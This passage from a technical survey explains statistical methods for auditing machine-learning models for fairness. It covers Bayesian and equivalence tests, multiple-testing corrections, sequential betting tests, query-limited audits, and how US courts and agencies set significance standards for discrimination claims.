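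The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values are before anyone sees the data. Ferrara and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution with all four parameters equal to 1, which makes every set of four cell probabilities equally plausible. The counts follow a multinomial distribution, and combining the two gives a posterior distribution that is also Dirichlet, with each parameter equal to a cell's count plus 1. Software draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior, computes the disparity for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a credible interval. The test rejects equal selection rates at the 0.05 level if the interval excludes zero.

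For the firm whose model selected 6 of 8 applicants from group A and 2 of 8 from group B, the four parameters are 7, 3, 3 and 7. The disparity has a posterior mean of 0.40 and a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.75, which just includes zero. The posterior probability that group B has the higher selection rate is 0.028. Doubling that probability gives 0.057, which lies between the z-test's p-value of 0.046 and the 0.13 from Fisher's exact test.

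For very small groups, the prior has too much influence on these intervals, although Ferrara and colleagues describe them as calibrated for any sample size. Under this prior, a group's selection rate is as likely to be above one half as below it. For the two girls, the credible interval runs from −0.190 to 0.488, which excludes the observed gap of about −0.20. If a group has only one member, and the model selects that person and 10% of everyone else, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.89, and the test reports a disparity in the group's favour. A model with no disparity would select that person 10% of the time, so the test would report a false disparity at twice the error rate the auditor asked for.

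A prior based on the training data can largely determine the result for a very small group. With the strongest such prior that Ferrara and colleagues tried, the interval for the two girls became −0.195 to 0.000. This is almost a finding of unfairness, and nearly all the evidence for it would have come from the training data. The prior hardly matters in larger groups. For a group of 1,522 people, the ends of the Bayesian interval were within 0.003 of those from the formula.

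The threshold of 30 is a rule of thumb. On the census data, the method reported 1,159 disparities across all groups and 20 train-test splits with a threshold of 1. It reported 1,098 with a threshold of 10, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every higher value up to 1,000. The exact threshold therefore makes little difference to the number of findings. These counts don't show whether the findings are correct, because nobody knows the true disparities in this population.

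Ferrara and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, on four benchmark data sets: the census incomes, COMPAS, 1,000 German loan applicants and 649 Portuguese students. Besides the fixed thresholds described earlier, they tested a score by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the population. No cutoff on this score separated the significant disparities from the rest. For example, a gap of 0.30 in a group with 1% of the population scores 0.003, while a gap of 0.01 in a group with half the population scores 0.005. When they compared true positive rates instead of selection rates, the intervals became wider, as expected with smaller counts.

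### Groups too small for any finding

Some groups are so small that the test can't report a disadvantage even if the model rejects every member. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can report one. If the rejection rate among everyone else is a known value q, and the model rejects all n members of a group, the posterior probability that the group's rejection rate is below q is qⁿ⁺¹. The test reports a disadvantage when this probability is 0.025 or less, which gives the minimum of 35 when q is 0.9.

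| Share of everyone else rejected | Smallest group in which the test can report a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

A useful audit needs far more people than this, because the table assumes the most extreme result possible. Suppose the model rejects 95% of a group of 35 and 90% of everyone else, so members of the group are half as likely to be selected. The model would reject all 35 in only 17% of test sets, and an audit would not detect the disparity in the other 83%.

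*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends describing such a group as unresolved rather than fair. The audit should report the group's raw disparity, the confidence interval, the number of people and the smallest disparity the test could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or pool the group with similar ones, although pooling can hide a disparity that affects only one of them. A rule that excludes everyone from a small village is discriminatory even if too few people live there for the test to detect it. If there is reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features the model uses, how the protected attribute could affect the outcome, and the organisation's documented practices.

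### Testing against a tolerance

A test of exact equality has a threshold set by the sample size, although Ferrara and colleagues present significance testing as an alternative to arbitrary thresholds. With 100,000 people per group, the threshold is a gap of 0.004, whether or not a gap of that size is harmful. To test whether a disparity is large enough to matter, the auditor has to choose a tolerance.

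A firm that wants to show that its disparity is within the tolerance can use two one-sided tests, a procedure that Schuirmann introduced in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. The null hypothesis is now that the disparity is at least δ in one direction or the other. With d for the observed disparity and SE for its standard error, the auditor computes

z₁ = (d + δ)/SE and z₂ = (d − δ)/SE

and concludes that the disparity is smaller than δ if z₁ is at least 1.645 and z₂ is at most −1.645. Each test has a significance level of 0.05. The pair needs no correction for multiple testing, because, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the disparity can't be above δ and below −δ at once, so at most one rejection can be false. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence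 interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

Suppose a model selects 30.0% of 100,000 people in group A and 29.5% of 100,000 in group B. The standard error is 0.00204, so the ordinary z-test gives z = 2.45 and a p-value of 0.014, and the auditor rejects equal selection rates. The 95% interval for the disparity runs from 0.001 to 0.009. With a tolerance of 0.02,

z₁ = (0.005 + 0.02)/0.00204 = 12.2 and z₂ = (0.005 − 0.02)/0.00204 = −7.3

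so both one-sided tests reject as well. The two conclusions are compatible: the disparity is probably not zero, and it is almost certainly smaller than two percentage points.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) turns this into a rule with three outcomes. A model passes if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, there is not enough information to decide.

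| Selection rates | People per group | p-value for zero disparity | 90% interval | Result with a tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 100 | 0.43 | −0.054 to 0.154 | Insufficient information |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 to 0.083 | Insufficient information |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.040 to 0.060 | Fail |
| 0.300 and 0.295 | 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Pass |

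The second and fourth rows have nearly the same p-value, but only the model in the fourth row passes.

Huang and Hooker argue that this rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the firm that controls the model. Under an ordinary significance test, a firm benefits from supplying little data because a small sample rarely produces a significant disparity, whereas under their rule a small sample can't produce a pass. Even if a model selects 27.5% of both groups, the firm needs data on about 8,500 people per group for an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.02. Huang and Hooker's formula gives about 6,200 because it considers only one of the two limits. With that many people per group, the same model would pass only 60% of the time.

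An auditor who wants to prove a violation needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the disparity is no larger than δ. Singh and colleagues recommend this version for external audits and suggest that a firm's internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses. For the original hiring data, the one-sided p-value is 0.02 with a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.07 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the auditor could prove a violation only for the 0.01 tolerance. By Singh and colleagues' formula, an auditor needs about 3,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of proving that a disparity of 0.05 exceeds a tolerance of 0.02.

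Tang and colleagues call this "violation certification" and apply it to COMPAS. They conclude that the gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants exceeds a tolerance of one percentage point, but not three, at both 90% and 95% confidence. They again treat the value for white defendants as known. When the sampling error of both groups is included, the lower limit for the gap is 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%, so the one-point violation is certified only at 90%.

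They also propose more sensitive tests for early warnings, where missing a real disparity is worse than a false alarm. With their settings, the most sensitive test raises a false alarm in 12.6% of large-sample audits when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance. Part of its statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which carries no information about the disparity and produces false alarms in 5% of audits even when there is no disparity. It is simpler to run the ordinary one-sided test at a 12.6% significance level. If the true disparity exceeds the tolerance by two standard errors, the ordinary test detects it 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the new test.

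### An audit of medical approvals

Health insurers in the United States often require prior authorisation, which is approval of a treatment before they agree to pay for it. Anterior sells software that recommends either approving a request or passing it to a human reviewer. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their company's product on 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed. They compared groups by how often the software disagreed with the nurses rather than by approval rates, because medical needs differ between groups.

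Selvaraj and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test only as a first screen. They based their decision on whether the 95% interval for the difference in error rates lay within five percentage points of zero. They also calculated each test's power to detect a five-point difference and required power of at least 0.80 before concluding there was no meaningful disparity.

| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | p-value | 95% interval, percentage points | Power |
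|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | 0.36 | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | 0.43 | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | 0.80 | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | 0.92 | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |

None of the p-values is close to 0.05, so a significance test alone would not have distinguished the four comparisons. Selvaraj and colleagues found no meaningful disparity by sex, age or socioeconomic status but called the result for race inconclusive. The adjusted results are a stronger reason for this caution than the low power, since the unadjusted interval for race already reflects the small sample and still lies inside the tolerance. When they adjusted for differences between medical guidelines and for one other patient characteristic at a time, all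 three intervals for race extended beyond five points. Race was also missing from most records, and the 920 patients whose race was documented may not resemble the others.

The tolerance is generous. The software's error rate is about 6%, so a group with an error rate of 11%, nearly twice as high, would be at the limit. With a tolerance of two points, the comparisons by sex and age would still pass, but the one by socioeconomic status would be inconclusive. The error rate also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary referrals to a reviewer. If the software made more wrong approvals for one group and more unnecessary referrals for another, their error rates could match even though only the second group faced extra delays.

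### Who should set the tolerance

A tolerance is a judgement about how much unequal treatment is acceptable, so it can't be calculated from the test set. Selvaraj and colleagues call five points the smallest difference that matters in their line of work, but they do not say how they chose it, and their company benefits from a wide tolerance. A regulator, or someone else who doesn't stand to gain from the result, is better placed to set the tolerance. That person must set it before seeing the data, because anyone who knows the interval can pick a tolerance that just contains it.

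Singh and colleagues suggest treating the disparity in the system the model will replace, such as current medical practice, as acceptable for now. This ensures that the model does not increase the disparity by more than the test can detect. The objection is that it also accepts any discrimination in the old system.

Official tolerances exist for some purposes, but they can give different results. Huang and Hooker tested car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, comparing postal areas where most residents belong to minorities with other areas of similar risk. They took one tolerance, 5% of the average price, from a draft Colorado insurance rule and another from the four-fifths rule for employment. A company had to meet both, and all 34 failed. Their published intervals show that the 5% tolerance determined this result. Under the four-fifths ratio alone, 17 companies would have passed,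 nine would have failed, and there would have been too little information to judge the other eight. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that neither figure is based on an analysis of harm to consumers, which they list as future work.

Critics can fairly object that any tolerance permits some discrimination, and that a small percentage may affect many people. In the example with rates of 30.0% and 29.5%, the model would have selected 500 more people from group B if it had selected them at group A's rate. The auditor should state that number next to the percentage. The auditor should also publish the interval with the verdict, so that readers with a stricter tolerance can apply their own.

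## Many groups, many metrics and repeated looks

An audit rarely consists of a single test. Suppose an auditor compares each of 8 groups with everyone else on 6 metrics, which makes 48 tests. If the model has no disparities and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false rejection at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸ = 0.91, and the average number of false rejections is 2.4. In a real audit the tests are not independent, because all six metrics come from the same decisions. This usually lowers the 0.91 probability, but the average stays at 2.4.

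### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by testing each of m hypotheses at α/m, which is 0.05/48 ≈ 0.00104 here. The correction works however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

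Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1) and so on, and rejects each hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. At most m − m₀ hypotheses come before the first true one, so its limit is at most α/m₀. By Bonferroni's argument, the probability that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most α.

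The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are false. For m tests, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. On average, true null hypotheses produce at most m × kα/m = kα p-values at or below that limit, which is a share α of the k rejections. The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below α when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. For any other dependence, the auditor can divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 4.46 for 48 tests.

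In the following example, the auditor has tested one metric in eight groups.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Methods that reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | All three |
| 0.0065 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.0188 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
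| 0.033 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.036 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.048 | 0.00625 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | None |
| 0.60 | 0.00625 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

Without a correction, the auditor would reject seven hypotheses. The p-value of 0.033 is above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the method still rejects that hypothesis because the next p-value, 0.036, is below its limit. The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so the auditor can't use it to determine how many of the method's six rejections are false. An auditor can loosen the limits for groups with weak evidence of a disparity by adding tests that are sure to reject.

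All of these corrections reduce power. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has 32% power at 0.05/48. To get back to 80% power when the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.25, the auditor would need about 2,700 people per group instead of 1,250.

Whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. If a model passes only when all 48 disparities are shown to lie within a tolerance, each test can keep its 0.05 level. A model with one excessive disparity can pass only if the test of that disparity wrongly places it within the tolerance, which has a probability of at most 5%. But a model whose disparities are all within the tolerance still has to pass all 48 tests, and if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, it will almost never do so.

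### Corrections and permutation counts

The Bonferroni limit for 48 tests is 0.05/48, or 1/960. A permutation test with 959 shuffles has a smallest possible p-value of exactly 1/960, so with fewer shuffles no result can meet the limit. With exactly 959, a test meets it only if no shuffle is as extreme as the real data, so in practice the auditor needs many more shuffles.

A false p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing, as in Phipson and Smyth's example of the 30,000 genes. Suppose an auditor runs the 48 tests on a model with no disparities, using 100 shuffles each and software that reports b/m. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0 is 1 − (100/101)⁴⁸ = 0.38, so the familywise error rate is 38% rather than the 5% the auditor believes it to be.

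Joshi's recidivism audit applied 14 definitions of fairness to four models, or about 56 tests, for which the Bonferroni limit is 0.0009. Joshi reported a p-value of 0 for four accuracy gaps, which would put all four below the limit. The recomputed p-values for the two clearest gaps are 0.005 and 0.008, both above the limit.

### Certifying some groups and flagging others

When an auditor divides people by race, sex and age at once, the groups overlap heavily, and Bonferroni limits are stricter than necessary. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to account for the overlap in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2024). They define a group's disparity as its average on some metric minus a target, such as the average for everybody. An auditor can certify groups whose disparity is acceptable, or flag groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate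 worse than a false flag, so they control the familywise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags.

Certification works as follows:

1. Resample the whole test set with replacement, and recompute the target and every group's disparity.
2. For each group, subtract the original disparity from the resampled one, and scale the result to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest scaled difference across all groups.
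4. Repeat this, for example 500 times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. Use that value, scaled back for each group, as the margin between the group's observed disparity and its lower bound.

If the largest error is within the limit, so are all the others. In large samples, the probability that at least one bound is wrong is therefore 5%. Overlapping groups tend to have errors in the same direction, which makes the largest error smaller. Very small groups still get wide margins. With the settings that Cherian and Candès use, halving a group's size multiplies its margin by about 1.4 if the group makes up more than 1% of the data, but by about four if it makes up less.

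The flagging procedure estimates each group's standard error from the resamples, computes a one-sided p-value from the normal curve, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. Because each p-value comes from a formula, using 500 resamples doesn't limit how small it can be. The procedure provably controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the target is known and either the groups don't overlap or the metric is a yes-or-no outcome. For a collection with infinitely many possible groups, one option is to use half the data to find a short list and the other half to test it.

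The certificates are less reliable in small test sets. In one simulation, the bounds should all have held together in 90% of trials, but they did so in 81% with 200 records and 88% with 1,600. When Cherian and Candès used flagging to test income predictions for 89 groups of Californians, they allowed a false discovery rate of 10%, and the actual rate never exceeded 4.5%. They explain that the rate was low because few groups have a disparity exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely. A rate that low can also mean that the procedure flagged few groups.

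The paper tests ProPublica's COMPAS data for groups whose false positive rate is more than five points above average. It flags nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants it flags mainly the younger ones, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would miss. It also flags three groups for a positive predictive value more than five points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single disparity. The paper gives the number of groups in the false positive audit as both 58 and 48. Anyone repeating the audit would need the correct number because the Benjamini–Hochberg limits depend on it.

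They also certify, at 90% confidence, that the positive predictive value is at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This bound accounts for sampling error in both groups, unlike the interval that Tang and colleagues obtained by empirical likelihood. Tang and colleagues also use "certify" differently, to mean that a test found no significant disparity, which may only reflect a small sample.

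### Looking at the data repeatedly

A firm that keeps using its model may want to test it as new decisions arrive. Suppose the model has no disparity and the auditor repeats the z-test on all the data collected so far, at equal intervals, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with 20, and it approaches 100% if the auditor never stops looking. Testing each month's applicants separately carries a higher chance of a false alarm, 46% within a year, because the monthly tests are independent.

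One remedy is to halve the significance level each time, using α/2 for the first batch of data, α/4 for the second and so on. The levels add up to no more than α, however long the monitoring lasts. But if α is 0.05, the level for the tenth batch is about 0.00005, and a permutation test needs at least 20,479 shuffles to reach it. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that the auditor can check after every decision without this correction.

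### Testing by betting

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. In each round, the model decides on one person from group A and one from group B. Before seeing the decisions, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, positive to bet that A has the higher selection rate. With 1 for a selected person and 0 for a rejected one, the round multiplies the auditor's wealth by

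1 + λ(decision for A − decision for B)

With a stake of 0.125, wealth grows by 12.5% if the model selects only the person from A, shrinks by 12.5% if it selects only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same.

| Round | Selected | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | Neither | 1 | 1.125 |
| 3 | A only | 1.125 | 1.266 |
| 4 | B only | 0.875 | 1.107 |
| 5 | A only | 1.125 | 1.246 |

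The auditor rejects the null hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 0.05 level. If the selection rates are equal, each bet multiplies wealth by 1 on average, whatever the stake, so wealth can grow only by luck. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the probability were higher, an auditor who stopped at 20 would have an average wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor can also report 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which is a valid p-value at any time.

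The stake affects how quickly the test detects a real disparity. For selection rates of 0.30 and 0.25, the best constant stake is 0.125, and wealth then takes a little under 1,000 rounds on average to reach 20. A stake above about 0.25 loses money in the long run even though the disparity is real. The auditor doesn't know the rates, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after every round using earlier results. Detection then takes somewhat longer than with the best constant stake. Their printed formula subtracts the previous stake where the standard rule adds it, so a test coded from it would have less power. Its false alarm rate would be unaffected, because the guarantee holds for any stake set before each round.

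On credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests on successive batches. The uncorrected permutation tests had far too many false alarms, and those with halved significance levels were usually slower than betting to detect a disparity. Betting stayed within its error rate and almost always stopped soonest among tests with the same rate of false alarms. They did not compare it with other sequential tests. The guarantee also holds if the population or the model changes, provided the two groups' rates stay equal to each other. It fails if the same applicants keep reappearing, because the auditor would be betting on known results.

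If the data run out before wealth reaches 1/α, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if wealth is at least U/α. With a wealth of 8, the auditor rejects 40% of the time. This is statistically valid, but two auditors with identical data could reach opposite verdicts, which would be hard to defend to the firm or to the applicants.

The method can also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, by placing one bet in each direction and rejecting if either reaches 2/α. For several groups, Chugg and colleagues order them and bet on each neighbouring pair. Eight groups need seven bets, and the test rejects when any bet reaches 7/α, which is 140 at α = 0.05. This can be slow if the rates change gradually along the order. If each group's rate is one percentage point below the previous group's, the first and last groups differ by seven points, but no bet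 compares them. The number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a one-point gap takes about 49 times as long as detecting a seven-point gap.

### Audits with a limited number of queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for every query to a model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* presents a test that can find compliance as well as a violation. After each query, the test finds the best-fitting pair of selection rates with a gap above the tolerance and the best-fitting pair with a gap within it. It then divides the likelihood of the answers so far under the first pair by their likelihood under the second. The test reports a violation if the logarithm of this ratio reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and compliance if it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, it stops without a verdict.

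These limits come from a test of two fully specified hypotheses. Here the rates are fitted after seeing the data, whereas a bettor must choose the stake beforehand. The limits therefore don't guarantee the nominal error rates, as the paper acknowledges. Its experiments compared women and men with a tolerance of 0.05 and 20 runs per model. The results below are for one model on each data set.

| Data and metric | Actual gap | Average queries | Correct verdict | No verdict |
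|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California survey, selection rate | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California survey, true positive rate | 0.020 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The test needs far fewer people when the gap is far from the tolerance, but often ends without a decision when the gap is close to it. A fixed test with the full budget was right in at least 95% of runs. In the last row, though, the fixed test couldn't be wrong, because it used all 3,362 people with high incomes in the pool, and the paper computed the correct answer from those same people.

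For the second row, access to the model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) reduced the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. But that version looks for a gap in average logits instead of selection rates, and a model can have one gap without the other.

Auditors can also use fewer queries by choosing which records to ask about. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents an algorithm that queries sets of people, one from each group, and learns only which of them the model favours. It keeps a list of possible rules that fit the answers so far, and queries a set only if those rules give different answers for it. On COMPAS data, its estimate of the disparity was off by 0.00002, about half the error of an earlier method.

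An error that small can only refer to a fixed set of records. The gap in high-risk labels between Black and white defendants has a standard error of 0.013 when used as an estimate for a wider population. Ajarra and Basu estimate a disparity but do not test its significance. The records their algorithm selects aren't a random sample, so an auditor can't apply the usual z-test to them.

### Choosing the test after seeing the results

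Corrections work only if the auditor counts every test, including unreported ones. Suppose an auditor tests six independent metrics on a model with no disparities, picks the direction of each one-sided test from the data, and publishes only the smallest p-value. Each test then has an actual false-positive rate of 10%, and the probability of finding at least one false disparity to publish is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. A firm that wants to look fair can instead publish only a non-significant result. If its model has a disparity in all six metrics, and each independent test has 80% power, at least one test will be non-significant in 74% of audits.

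In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe both practices and demonstrate them on US survey data about medical care. They trained a model to predict how much care people would use and tested its predictions for disparities across 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, they report these intervals in percentage points.

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
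|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

Only the gap in selection rates survives the correction. (The paper's text gives the error rate instead, but the intervals contradict this.) Meding and Hagendorff use the example to argue for adjusted intervals, but it also shows how a firm could abuse the adjustment by adding tests. The error-rate gap has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0007 and loses significance only because the analysis includes 133 other attributes, most of which nobody would have asked about. An auditor who had planned to test only race, on these three metrics, would have used a limit of 0.05/3 = 0.017 and reported the disparity. The set of tests to correct for therefore also has to be fixed in advance.

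No correction helps when the metrics really disagree. In the same data, four of 12 metrics pointed to a bias against white people and eight to a bias against Black people. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* includes a more extreme case, a model trained on the Adult data to select women and men at equal rates. Its gap in selection rates was only 0.004, but its gap in true positive rates was 0.323. A firm could truthfully publish the first figure and leave out the second.

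*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes computing results for every combination of reasonable choices in designing and evaluating a model. In a case study on predicting public health care coverage, different ways of evaluating the same model led to very different fairness scores. Computing every combination makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result, but someone still has to decide which combinations are relevant to the people affected.

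The simplest protection is a dated plan, written before anyone runs the model on the test set. It should list the groups, metrics, directions, tolerances and correction, and include a schedule for when the auditor will look at the data. Meding and Hagendorff recommend registering such plans publicly, as many scientific journals allow for experiments. An auditor who notices a disparity outside the plan should report it as exploratory and test it on new records, where a single test at the 0.05 level is enough.

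## Significance standards in discrimination law and audit rules

Many audit reports judge a disparity by one of two thresholds from US discrimination law that date from the 1970s. The Supreme Court's threshold is two standard deviations, and the federal agencies' is a selection-rate ratio of four-fifths. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

### Two or three standard deviations

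In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a defendant named Rodrigo Partida argued that Hidalgo County, Texas, kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. The Supreme Court compared this with random drawing, which would produce about 870 × 0.791 = 688 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of

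√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 12.0

The observed number was therefore 349/12.0 = 29 standard deviations below the expected number. Courts often say "standard deviation" where statisticians would say "standard error", so the 29 is a z statistic. The Court added that in samples this large, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random.

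| Standard deviations | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0013 |

"Two or three" is thus a loose standard, since the upper limit allows only one-seventeenth as many false alarms as the lower. A federal appeals judge, Kayatta (2014), in *Jones v. City of Boston*, pointed out that every number greater than three is also greater than two. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96, the usual 0.05 level. (Kayatta equates three standard deviations with a p-value of about 0.5%, but the two-sided value is 0.27%.)

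The Supreme Court put the probability of Partida's result at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. An exact binomial calculation agrees, giving about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵. The normal curve gives about 10⁻¹⁸⁶, so an auditor who converted 29 standard deviations directly into a p-value would understate it by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰. The Court also tried a narrower comparison group, people over 25 with some schooling, of whom 65% were Mexican-American. That put the probability at less than 1 in 10⁵⁰, still far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

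The statistics helped establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that the other side has to answer it. The Court also relied on the subjective way commissioners chose the jurors and on the state's failure to call those commissioners as witnesses.

### The choice of comparison group

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court applied the same calculation to employment. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them (3.7%) Black. The government compared that share with the 15.4% of teachers who were Black in the city and county together. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a 50% Black teaching staff. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%.

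| Comparison group | Expected Black hires | Standard deviation | Observed shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county, 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| County only, 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The Court sent the case back for a decision on the relevant labour market. It said it had given its figures to show how much the choice of comparison group matters, not to suggest that statistical proof requires precise significance calculations.

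In dissent, Justice Stevens reported a law clerk's calculation that random hiring from the county alone would produce a disparity this large only about 5% of the time. The exact one-sided probability is 0.046, which doubles to 0.09 for a two-sided test. The 15 hires are therefore significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test but fall short of two standard deviations in a two-sided test.

An auditor of a hiring model usually has records of everyone who applied. The Court said in Hazelwood that such records would be "very relevant" to that case. With them, the auditor does not have to guess at the labour market, although they leave out people whom the employer discouraged from applying.

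### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that the procedure is valid for the job, so a ratio below 0.80 does not by itself establish a violation.

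Under the Guidelines, a gap that passes the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and one that fails may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. The Guidelines set no significance level or minimum sample size, and do not define practical significance.

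These qualifications matter because the four-fifths rule ignores sample size. The hiring model's ratio of 0.83 passes, even though the difference between its selection rates is 2.50 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of 0.012. If a model selects 30 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in the other, the ratio of 0.67 fails, but the difference is only 1.63 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 0.41 to 1.09.

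Small samples can also make a fair model fail. If a model selects 25% of each group in the population, more than a third of test sets with 100 people per group will have a ratio below 0.80. With 1,000 people per group, about 0.4% will.

### Jones v. City of Boston

The two standards conflicted directly in a lawsuit over the Boston Police Department's drug tests. The department tested officers' hair every year between 1999 and 2006, and 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets. The plaintiffs argued that the test produced false positives more often with types of hair common among Black people.

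Black officers tested positive 4.7 times as often as white officers, but their pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7% respectively, a ratio of 0.99. The trial judge ruled for the department, reasoning that the four-fifths rule concerns selection rates, so the court should compare pass rates (Califano and Kappelman, 2012).

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Boston, reversed that part of the ruling in 2014. Writing for the court, Judge Kayatta accepted the department's own figure of 7.14 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The pooled formula gives 7.6 from the same totals, so the department's experts may have used an exact test. The court held that a plaintiff who shows statistical significance does not also have to show practical significance to establish a prima facie case.

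Kayatta acknowledged arguments for considering practical significance. The EEOC's Guidelines treat it as relevant, a very small disparity is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and an employer that tries to remove such a disparity may not succeed. But the court knew of no generally accepted measure of practical significance that judges could apply or explain to a jury.

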